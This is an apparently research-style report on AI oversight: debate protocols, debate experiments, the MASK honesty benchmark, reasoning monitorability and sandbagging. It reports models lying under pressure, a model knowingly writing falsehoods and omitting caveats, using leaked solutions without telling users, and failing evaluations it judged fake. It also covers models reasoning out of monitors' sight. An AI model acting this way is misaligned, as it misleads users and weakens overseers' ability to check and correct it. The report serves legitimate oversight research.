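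The oracle must therefore answer at points that correspond to no real question. For a database, the value at such a point generally combines all the entries, so the client needs someone trustworthy to compute it. It is hard to see what such a point would mean for human judgement. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

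In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign every answer. The model collects the signed answers and proves, without revealing them, that it has a complete record in which every signature is valid and the computation gives the claimed output. The client asks the oracle only for the public key that verifies the signatures. This works for every computation, including the odd-or-even example.

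The client has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. If the oracle is a doctor, the doctor must also make and sign every judgement that the computation uses, so the method saves the client work without reducing the doctor's. A model can't substitute its own predictions of the doctor's judgements, because it can't sign them.

### What the honest prover still has to do

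In the single-prover protocols, soundness no longer requires anyone to be truthful except the signer, if there is one. Completeness still requires a capable prover. In every protocol described so far in this section, the honest prover runs the entire computation, and in the formal versions it also asks the oracle all of the computation's questions.

If the oracle is a person, answering a million questions would take a million human judgements, which is the workload that oversight is meant to avoid. In the protocols for robust computations, the model can predict the person's answers instead, as the debaters do in doubly-efficient debate. But the client rejects the claim if a single checked answer is wrong. A model that predicts 99% of the answers correctly would pass 90 checks only about 40% of the time (0.99^90 ≈ 0.40), even though its output is right and it has hidden nothing.

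To allow for some mistakes, the client could check 400 answers and accept up to 10 errors when ε = 0.05. A model with a 1% error rate would then pass more than 99% of the time, and a false output would pass less than 1% of the time. A sincere model that mispredicted 6% of the answers would still usually fail. In the terms used for self-proving models, it would have low verifiability.

Someone also has to write the computation down. Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both represent it as a circuit, a fixed diagram of logical operations in which some gates query the oracle. For the contract, this means deciding in advance which questions the lawyer should answer and how to combine the answers into a verdict. A model that judges the contract correctly from experience, without going through those questions, has no record to prove. Using the model itself as the circuit doesn't help, because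 the proof would establish only that the model gave this answer.

Debate is more flexible here because Alice can choose her subclaims as she goes. If a model wrote the circuit for a single-prover protocol, the client would have to check that the circuit answers the question, much as readers of a Lean proof have to check the theorem statement.

### When the client can play the opponent

The line between debate and single-prover protocols is less sharp than it looks. Chiesa and colleagues show that some debates need only one prover, because the client can run the honest opponent's strategy itself. The conditions are as follows:

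- One fixed strategy for the opponent defeats every cheating prover with the required probability.
- That strategy runs in polynomial time.
- It uses only the public claim and the oracle, without the prover's witness.
- The honest prover wins with a true claim against this opponent. It needn't win against others.

The result is a single-prover protocol with the same error probabilities and the same work for the honest prover. Up to a constant factor, the client's running time is the sum of the judge's and the opponent's, and it makes at most as many oracle queries as the two are allowed in total. Chiesa and colleagues used this to show that debate cannot keep a prover's evidence secret for every computation with an oracle, because single-prover protocols can't either.

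Doubly-efficient debate meets the first two conditions, and also the third when Alice has no witness or keeps it to herself. In a debate over the odd-or-even question, the judge makes one query and Bob makes a million. If the client takes over Bob's part, it makes 1,000,001 queries, so the debate doesn't conflict with the impossibility result. Bob does work that the client could do in principle but lacks the resources for, and the client has to trust him to do it.

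In the sampling debate, Bob has much less work to do when each verdict is a majority vote, and he makes no oracle queries. The client can take over his part with almost no extra work and question Alice alone. The 293 debates in the example with 60 of 90 studies become 293 rounds of questioning. False claims then fail even if neither party is truthful, although Alice still has to know the answers to get a true claim accepted. This protocol relies on the limit on sensitivity where Chen and colleagues' protocols rely on robustness.

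The result does not cover the original debate game because the honest opponent in that game may need more than polynomial time. Prover-estimator debate fails the first condition because which Bob keeps Alice's payoff low may depend on her strategy. In practice, Bob would be a trained model. A client could run that model on its own computer, but this would not show whether the model's estimates were good enough to stop a false argument.

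## What debate experiments have called honest

In every protocol described so far, the honest side has to work out the answers itself. In most debate experiments, researchers instead choose questions with known answers, add a plausible wrong answer to each, and assign one answer to each of two copies of a language model. They treat the copy with the right answer as the honest debater. In this report's terms, that copy is assigned the true side. It didn't have to find the answer and may not believe it. The copy with the wrong answer follows the protocol just as closely, since its prompt tells it to defend that answer.

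These experiments can measure whether a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when somebody already knows which is which, but not how often a model would have picked the true one to defend.

### A story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Over three rounds, each debater wrote arguments of up to 150 words and could quote the story, and a tool marked the quotes that appeared in it. For comparison, the judge also answered once with no help and once after questioning a single "consultant", a model that argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

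| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues also rated the debaters with Elo, the rating system used in chess, scoring them separately for defending right and wrong answers. Models scored higher when defending the right answer, and both this advantage and the judge's accuracy grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Making a lone consultant more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy.

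So the truth was easier to defend here. The quotation tool may have helped, since the researchers point out that without it a debater could invent a different story. The models may also have been bad at arguing for a falsehood because their developers had trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

When people chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer. That debater had the story, but had usually picked poor quotes from it. Being assigned the right answer therefore gave a debater only part of the competence that the theory assumes. The debaters could probably have supplied the rest on most questions, given how well a model did when it read the story, but the experiment didn't require them to.

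Later work kept this set-up but pushed debaters harder to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters trained against copies of themselves, and the judge again saw the story only through quotes. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved the debaters' instructions instead. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they kept the more successful half and had a model write variants. In one run with their smallest model and ten questions, the prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (r = 0.892). But in a run with 100 questions, the "deception" prompts overtook the rationality prompts in the last two generations.

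These two findings are compatible. Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between identical debaters, so a prompt that helps a debater win helps both the copy defending the truth and its opponent. Their result provides little evidence about debates in which only the side defending the false answer has learned to deceive.

### When the model's own answer decides its side

Hiding a story from a judge limits its information but not its ability to reason. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) wanted judges that were also worse at reasoning. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated on nine tasks, judged by itself and three weaker models. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The remaining task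 involved images.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, but every judge did better still when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate brought a small gain or none, and Pro 1.5 did worse judging its own debates than answering alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore seems to come from giving the judge information it lacked.

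To see what happens when the model's own opinion determines its side, Kenton and colleagues then asked the model each question directly and went back to the debates they had already run. They called the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's reply the "protagonist". This is close to the sincere sense of honest, although the protagonist did not choose its side. Its answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the image questions.

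When the protagonist was wrong, its opponent was a copy of the same model, defending a true answer that the model had rejected. These cases are useful for separating truth from belief. A lone consultant arguing for its own answer convinced the judge about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones. A true answer can thus win even when the debater defending it would have answered differently. The judge still did better when the protagonist was right, but that doesn't show that sincerity helps, because the questions a model gets wrong also tend to be harder.

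Each question has only two answers, and the opponent is assigned the one the protagonist doesn't pick, so one debater always defends the right answer. If both copies had been free to choose, they would probably have agreed on most of the image questions that the model got wrong, and neither would have argued for the right answer.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that assigned-side experiments don't test lying, because a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. They tested sincerity directly, using questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

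In one experiment, four models answered each of 300 questions five times, and each model's most frequent reply was taken as its belief. Questions were discarded if any model changed its answer when they were reworded, which left 145. The models then debated one another from both sides, with a weaker model as judge. All four had higher Elo scores when they defended what they believed.

The judge's opinions might explain the sincere side's wins. Truth can't, because the questions had no correct answers. In debates where both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, the judge picked the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar text may well do, the sincere side would often have won because the judge already agreed with it. The quality of the arguments doesn't explain the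 wins, because when another model compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's beliefs, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

Speaking order also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found that taking turns made no significant difference to accuracy, but they had put the correct answer first or second at random. An advantage for the second speaker would then help the truth about as often as it hurt it, and could disappear from the average. If the true side always spoke last, researchers could mistake this advantage for an advantage of arguing for the truth.

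A model's choice of side isn't a reliable sign of its beliefs either. Carro and colleagues had models read a description of a judge with opposing views and then choose a side. The models often abandoned their own position for one that would suit the judge, but rarely did so without the description. A debater that chooses its side to win may therefore be less sincere than one whose side happens to match its belief.

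### Claims on which people already have opinions

Experiments on moral dilemmas can show whether belief helps a debater, but not whether debate leads a judge to the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, one assigned to argue that it was true and the other that it was false, and both had reference sources to cite.

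Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. With a single consultant, who was right half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The consultant sessions offer a more direct test of whether the truth is easier to defend. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of them switched. When it argued for the right answer to people who had started with the wrong one, about three-quarters did. The truth was more persuasive, but a falsehood with citations still won over half of those who had known better. (The two groups may also have differed in how sure they were to begin with.)

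The honest debater here was the one assigned the correct side, and nobody measured what GPT-4o believed. GPT-4o had probably learned the scientific consensus during training, so it probably believed the correct side. The experiment therefore can't separate the advantage of arguing for the truth from the advantage of arguing for what the model believes.

AI judges did well in the same study, reaching 78.5% accuracy when they imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs and 69.8% without such a role. A later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It used 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text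 and relied on their existing knowledge. The researchers told each copy to keep to one general position throughout, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards saying the same thing in different words.

The table shows how often judges picked the true statement before and after reading a debate. The AI judges received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
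|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The result for people is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the rise could come from unsure people answering again, and the final 57.6% is not far above chance. People who questioned a consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several people's verdicts were combined in a vote weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after.

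Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it tells the judge something new, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already. Gemma's result is more troubling for the idea that truth has a natural advantage. Its accuracy ended slightly below chance, so the false side won a little more than half of the debates. Speaking order can't explain this, since the debaters wrote simultaneously and the researchers presented the arguments in both orders. Having one side argue for a true answer that Opus probably believed wasn't enough to help a judge that couldn't weigh the arguments.

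People can also respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, produced debates about four detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to add logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or an early framing meant to influence how people read the rest. The rewritten side was sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one. Across 369 people, each of whom judged a single debate, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

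The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so this is the effect of tricks chosen because they seemed to work. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, which a judge could fairly take into account. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. Still, the verdict in this experiment depended partly on style, even though the debaters had equal access to the evidence and were told not to invent facts.

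### Debaters that have to work out the answer

Suppose a model finds the right answer to 70% of a set of questions, and a judge picks the right answer 88% of the time when one debater defends it. An experiment that assigns the sides will measure 88% accuracy. If two copies of the model instead defend whatever they believe, and they always agree, a judge who accepts their shared answer will be right 70% of the time. Debate can improve on this only if the second copy notices mistakes that the first missed.

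*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this ability on programming problems and on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model, the proposer, wrote its own solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued accordingly, and a weaker model that saw the same problem judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater was assigned a position, so this comes closest to testing sincere debaters, although the researchers measured only whether the critic was right.

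They compared debate with a consultant that also defended its own solution. The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, with consultant | Judge checks, with debate |
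|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also did less checking when it could rely on a critic's opinion. Every debater model could solve more problems than its judge, so a stronger model didn't guarantee a useful critic.

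Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. A good critic gave it something specific to check, such as an input on which a program failed. Later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws. If the critic misses the error, the false answer has two supporters and no opponent, which can't happen when researchers assign the sides.

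Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems, so the critic's advantage is hard to separate from other differences in ability. The experiment does show that debate between the same kinds of models can help or do nothing, depending on an ability that researchers take for granted when they assign sides.

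Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained the debaters. One Gemini model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. Neither had the correct answers. A smaller Gemini model judged whether Alice's final answer was right, and its votes, split between Alice and Bob, determined their rewards.

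On problems she hadn't trained on, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained with the same judge but without Bob, and 77.3% when the correct answers determined her reward. Training with Bob therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by relying on a weaker judge. The researchers had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms because, in early trials without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing longer and longer objections, whether or not Alice was right.

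One of Bob's prompts called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. His reward contradicted this instruction, because it still went up whenever the judge turned against Alice. By the end of training he rarely conceded, and he behaved just like a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against her.

In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions. He learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong, but when his task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too stubborn. So if the judge approves a wrong solution, we can't tell from the verdict alone whether Bob missed the flaw or recognised it and failed to persuade the judge.

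## Telling dishonesty from inability in a model

Suppose a hospital asks one AI model, Alice, to check a treatment plan, and another, Bob, to look for mistakes in her verdict. Alice approves the plan and Bob raises no objection, but one of the doses is ten times too high. Bob may have missed the error, noticed it and kept quiet, or sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The hospital sees the same silence in each case, but the remedies differ. A more capable Bob might catch an error he had missed, but greater ability won't help if he keeps quiet on purpose.

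To find the cause, a tester needs evidence of what the model knew, and the failed exchange rarely supplies it.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

MASK, a benchmark whose name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, gets this evidence by asking the model about the same fact in two different situations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a blank in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", and the tester knows how to fill the blank correctly (the rate was 11.4%). The test works as follows:

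1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. For instance, the model might have to write a press statement for a politician who boasts of having almost abolished poverty.
2. Separately, the tester asks the model about the fact in neutral terms, three times. If the blank takes a yes or no, the tester also asks two related questions.
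3. Another language model reads the replies and records how each one fills the blank. A reply like "some people say so" leaves it empty.
4. A program compares the records. If the press statement S differs from the neutral answer B, the model lied. If B differs from the truth T, the model was inaccurate.

The program never compares the press statement with the truth, so it can give any of these results:

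| Neutral answer | Press statement | Accurate? | Lied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | No |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |
| Varies | Below 5% | No clear belief | Not counted as a lie |

In the third row, the politician's office publishes a falsehood, but the model was mistaken, not dishonest. In the fourth row, the model lied even though the statement is true.

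In about a quarter of the public examples, the prompt states the fact, and the tester skips the neutral questions. These are the clearest cases, because ignorance can't explain why a model contradicts something in its prompt.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants the listener to accept. They don't test for that intention, but they chose scenarios in which the model's words could plausibly deceive someone and left out obvious fiction. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples, some of which reuse scenarios from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, MASK. Anthropic checks only whether the model's answer under pressure contradicts its stated belief. That is enough for a verifier, because a prover that changes its answer under pressure is unreliable whether or not it meant to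 deceive.

Other definitions mix honesty with accuracy. Ren and colleagues object to a 2023 evaluation by Anthropic that defined honesty as "providing accurate and factual information". *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own benchmark, treats honesty as part of truthfulness, alongside hallucination and sycophancy. If honesty means both saying what one believes and being right, a model that misremembers the poverty rate is as dishonest as one that lies about it. That definition may suit a user who only wants reliable answers, but it doesn't help diagnose a failure, and it lets a developer raise a model's "honesty" score by teaching it more facts.

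### Older and newer models

The 2025 paper tested 30 models. The table shows how often ten of them lied.

| Model | Examples on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

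The more capable models tended to be accurate on over 70% of the neutral questions. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). If anything, models with more knowledge were more likely to make statements that contradicted it.

Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdict matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also used a prompt meant to take it out of its role and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. An error rate of roughly one in seven is tolerable for comparing models 20 points apart, but too high for deciding whether one particular answer was a lie.

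Some newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses the 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3% for honesty, meaning it lied on 4.7% of them. The experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.9%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 44.5%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports scores on the public examples of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

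*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026), a preview of one researcher's project, reports that accuracy still rises with training computation among seven recent models. Most of the seven are about as honest as the old downward trend in honesty predicts, or less so, but two are much more honest than predicted and also at or near the top for accuracy. So whatever caused the trend, a developer can evidently produce a model that is both knowledgeable and hard to push into lying.

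The gains are also reversible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it that way, the model was more likely to write, for example, that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognised that these claims were false, but it wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

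A debater assigned a false answer does much the same thing, at the researchers' request. MASK cannot distinguish a model that follows instructions or plays a part from one that deceives for reasons of its own, and the replication project plans to separate them in its next phase. The difference matters for a fix because whoever controls the prompt can often prevent a false statement that comes from it. When Ren and colleagues put an instruction to be honest before each prompt, the honesty score rose by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B, though many lies remained and some of the gain may have come from evasion rather than candour.

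### Evasion and the honesty score

Ren and colleagues' headline score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can also raise it by dodging the question. No model they charted was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%, so on at least 27.4% it must have evaded, refused or shown no consistent belief. On the leaderboard, these cases make up about 25 to 35% of each model's total.

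A model can therefore look honest because it is confused. Suppose that, out of 100 examples, model A has a clear belief on 90 and contradicts it on 27, while model B has a clear belief on only 60 and contradicts it on 24. The honesty score counts examples without a clear belief as honest, so B scores 76% and A scores 73%, even though B contradicts its beliefs 40% of the time and A only 30%. The accuracy score counts those examples as wrong.

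Evasion can also be a way to deceive. According to the post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, the test classifies lies of omission as evasion. Omission is the obvious way for a critic like Bob to be dishonest. If he notices the excessive dose but writes only about the layout of the plan, MASK would not count that as a lie.

### What counts as a belief

Philosophers and researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues provisionally define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. They found that larger models pass these consistency checks more often, which they take as some support for speaking of beliefs.

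The three repetitions test for random variation. If a model answers "yes" to a neutral question 80% of the time, the chance that three replies agree is

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52.

Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question about 80% of the time. MASK, which compares three replies, would find a consistent answer in about half of all runs and no belief in the other half, though the model is the same. If the rate is 95%, the three replies agree about 86% of the time. If the tester sets the model to always give its most likely reply, all three will match, and the tester learns nothing from the repetition.

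Detecting answers that change with wording needs another test. Asked one way, a model might say every time that two medicines are safe to take together, and asked another way, say every time that they interact dangerously. Both answers can't be true. MASK's two related questions should catch this, and the model then has no belief on the point. Carro, Mester and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions on moral dilemmas and contested opinions because rewording changed at least one model's answer. Those questions had no agreed answers, and beliefs about plain facts are probably steadier.

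How strictly to test a model's beliefs is partly a judgement call. A stricter test finds fewer beliefs, so it also finds fewer lies. According to the replication project, a widely used version of the benchmark tested beliefs more strictly than the original paper did.

If a model knowingly gives the same false answer with and without pressure to lie, the MASK benchmark records that answer as the model's belief and counts the lie as a mistake. The method can only detect lying in a model that has a reason to lie in one situation but not the other.

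Oversight protocols can use the same comparison. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge can question a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy contradicts her, she is either lying or has no settled belief, and if it makes the same mistake, she is probably just wrong. But the check has to cover her main claim as well as the claims supporting it. For example, Alice might falsely argue that the number RSA-2048 is prime because none of 100 ranges contains a factor. She can't tell which range contains one, so she sincerely thinks that any given range very likely doesn't. Comparing her statements about the ranges with her beliefs would not expose the lie. Only the main claim contradicts what she believes, because she knows from a quick primality test that the number is composite.

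### Noticing a flaw without being able to name it

A model can also detect a flaw without being able to point it out. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to write critiques, mainly of summaries, and compared how well a model could produce answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and write critiques that identified flaws. Their measurements suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot, or do not, put into a critique.

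A tester wants to know whether a model fails because it cannot do the task or because it is holding back. Suppose the tester gives a model, Bob, 100 solutions with known flaws. He calls 80 of them wrong but points to the actual flaw in only 55. Some of the other 25 objections may be lucky guesses, so the tester should also count how often he calls correct solutions wrong. Any remaining gap could come from poor explanation or from holding back, and the tester can't tell which from these counts.

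Training gives a little more evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge. It was rewarded for convincing the judge, so it was probably not holding back. The problem was either how it worded its objections or the judge. The critics that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested mostly approved bad solutions, so they seem to have had more trouble noticing flaws than describing them.

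How much this gap matters depends on the protocol. If Bob can only say "this is wrong", he will lose a doubly-efficient debate. In prover-estimator debate, he can express the same hunch by giving the main claim a low probability, though he still needs sensible probabilities for the subclaims.

### When the reasoning is out of sight

Written reasoning has been the most convenient evidence of what a model knew. Anthropic used it to tell that Mythos 5.1 recognised the moon-landing hoax as false. This evidence is becoming scarcer. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. AISI also published a shorter account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

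The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The result means that a model can now do a fair amount of thinking without writing it down, but it doesn't show that models use this ability to hide anything.

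Better general training seems to be one reason models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that start out better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing down their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers conclude that this monitoring will become harder as developers scale models up.

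A tester most needs a record of the prover's reasoning when the prover fails. If Bob wrongly approves the treatment plan and his notes show that he used the wrong patient's weight, the cause is clear. Without notes, the hospital has to guess whether he made a mistake or lied. And if he can choose what his notes contain, even a detailed record of an innocent mistake is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what its own reasoning contains.

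Researchers can also try to read the model's internal state. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity at a given word in ordinary language. Another model then looked for places where these descriptions differed from what Mythos 5.1 wrote. Most of the conversations it examined were ones from an early version that monitoring had already flagged. In one pattern, the model internally treated a caveat as important but left it out of its reply. This is direct evidence that the model could have given the caveat and did not, so far as one can trust the descriptions, which also come from a trained model.

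### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can, undermines tests of ability because failure doesn't prove inability. A model that spots a dosing error was able to spot it, but a model that misses the error may have been unable or unwilling to find it. A score of 70% therefore shows that the model can solve at least 70% of the problems.

MASK's approach doesn't carry over easily, because it relies on a neutral question that gives the model no reason to lie. A model that deliberately underperforms may have a reason to do so in every test, which leaves the tester with no neutral condition for comparison. Disguising the test would help, but models increasingly detect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's published figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit conversations, readings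 of the model's internal state linked an awareness of being tested to some concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. However, its review of the early version found a pattern it calls knowingly failing a refusal evaluation, in which the model thinks the environment is fake. This pattern concerns the model's willingness to refuse requests, not its ability to solve problems, but it shows that a poor test result may not reflect what the test was meant to measure.

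Success can mislead testers too. Anthropic also gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were available in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same package. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. A tester who didn't know about the leak would credit the model with an ability it hadn't shown, and might then rely on it as a prover for problems with no available solution.

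### One honest prover for each question

In refereed delegation, a client who has found an honest server can keep using it for any input. A model's ability varies from question to question, and its honesty may too. A model protects the client on a question only if, for that question, it follows the protocol, says what it believes, and can find and defend the true answer.

The assumption for servers is that at least one is honest on all inputs, while the assumption for models is that for each question, at least one is both honest and capable on that question. The assumption for models is weaker in one respect, because a different model can satisfy it for each question. But the client can't ensure that it holds by vetting one provider once.

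Suppose each of two provers is honest on 95% of questions and capable on 90%, and that the two properties are unrelated. A prover then does its job on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of questions and fails on 14.5%. Out of 1,000 questions it fails on 145:

- on 95 it is honest but not capable;
- on 45 it is capable but not honest;
- on 5 it is neither.

Perfect honesty would still leave 100 failures, and perfect ability would leave 50. (A MASK score of 95% doesn't supply the first figure, since it comes from deliberate pressure and counts evasion as honest.)

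The client loses its protection only if both provers fail on the same question, and how often that happens depends on how much their failures overlap. If each prover fails independently on 14.5% of questions, both fail on 0.145² = 2.1%. If the second prover instead fails on half of the questions where the first fails, both fail on 7.3%.

Two provers can fail on the same questions without colluding, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 questions are easy and 200 are hard, and that each prover is capable on 99% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones, which still averages 90%. Even if the two fail independently within each group, both now fail on 5.0% of all questions and on about 24% of the hard ones. Two copies of one model may have even more failures in common. If they are incapable on exactly the same questions and only their dishonesty is independent,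 both fail on 10.2% of all questions. Even if having them compete removed all the dishonesty, both would still fail on 10%.

If a prover that fails on a yes-or-no question gives the wrong answer, the client sees a dispute whenever exactly one prover fails.

| How the failures overlap | Both fail, no dispute | One fails, dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.1% | 24.8% |
| Independent apart from shared difficulty | 5.0% | 18.9% |
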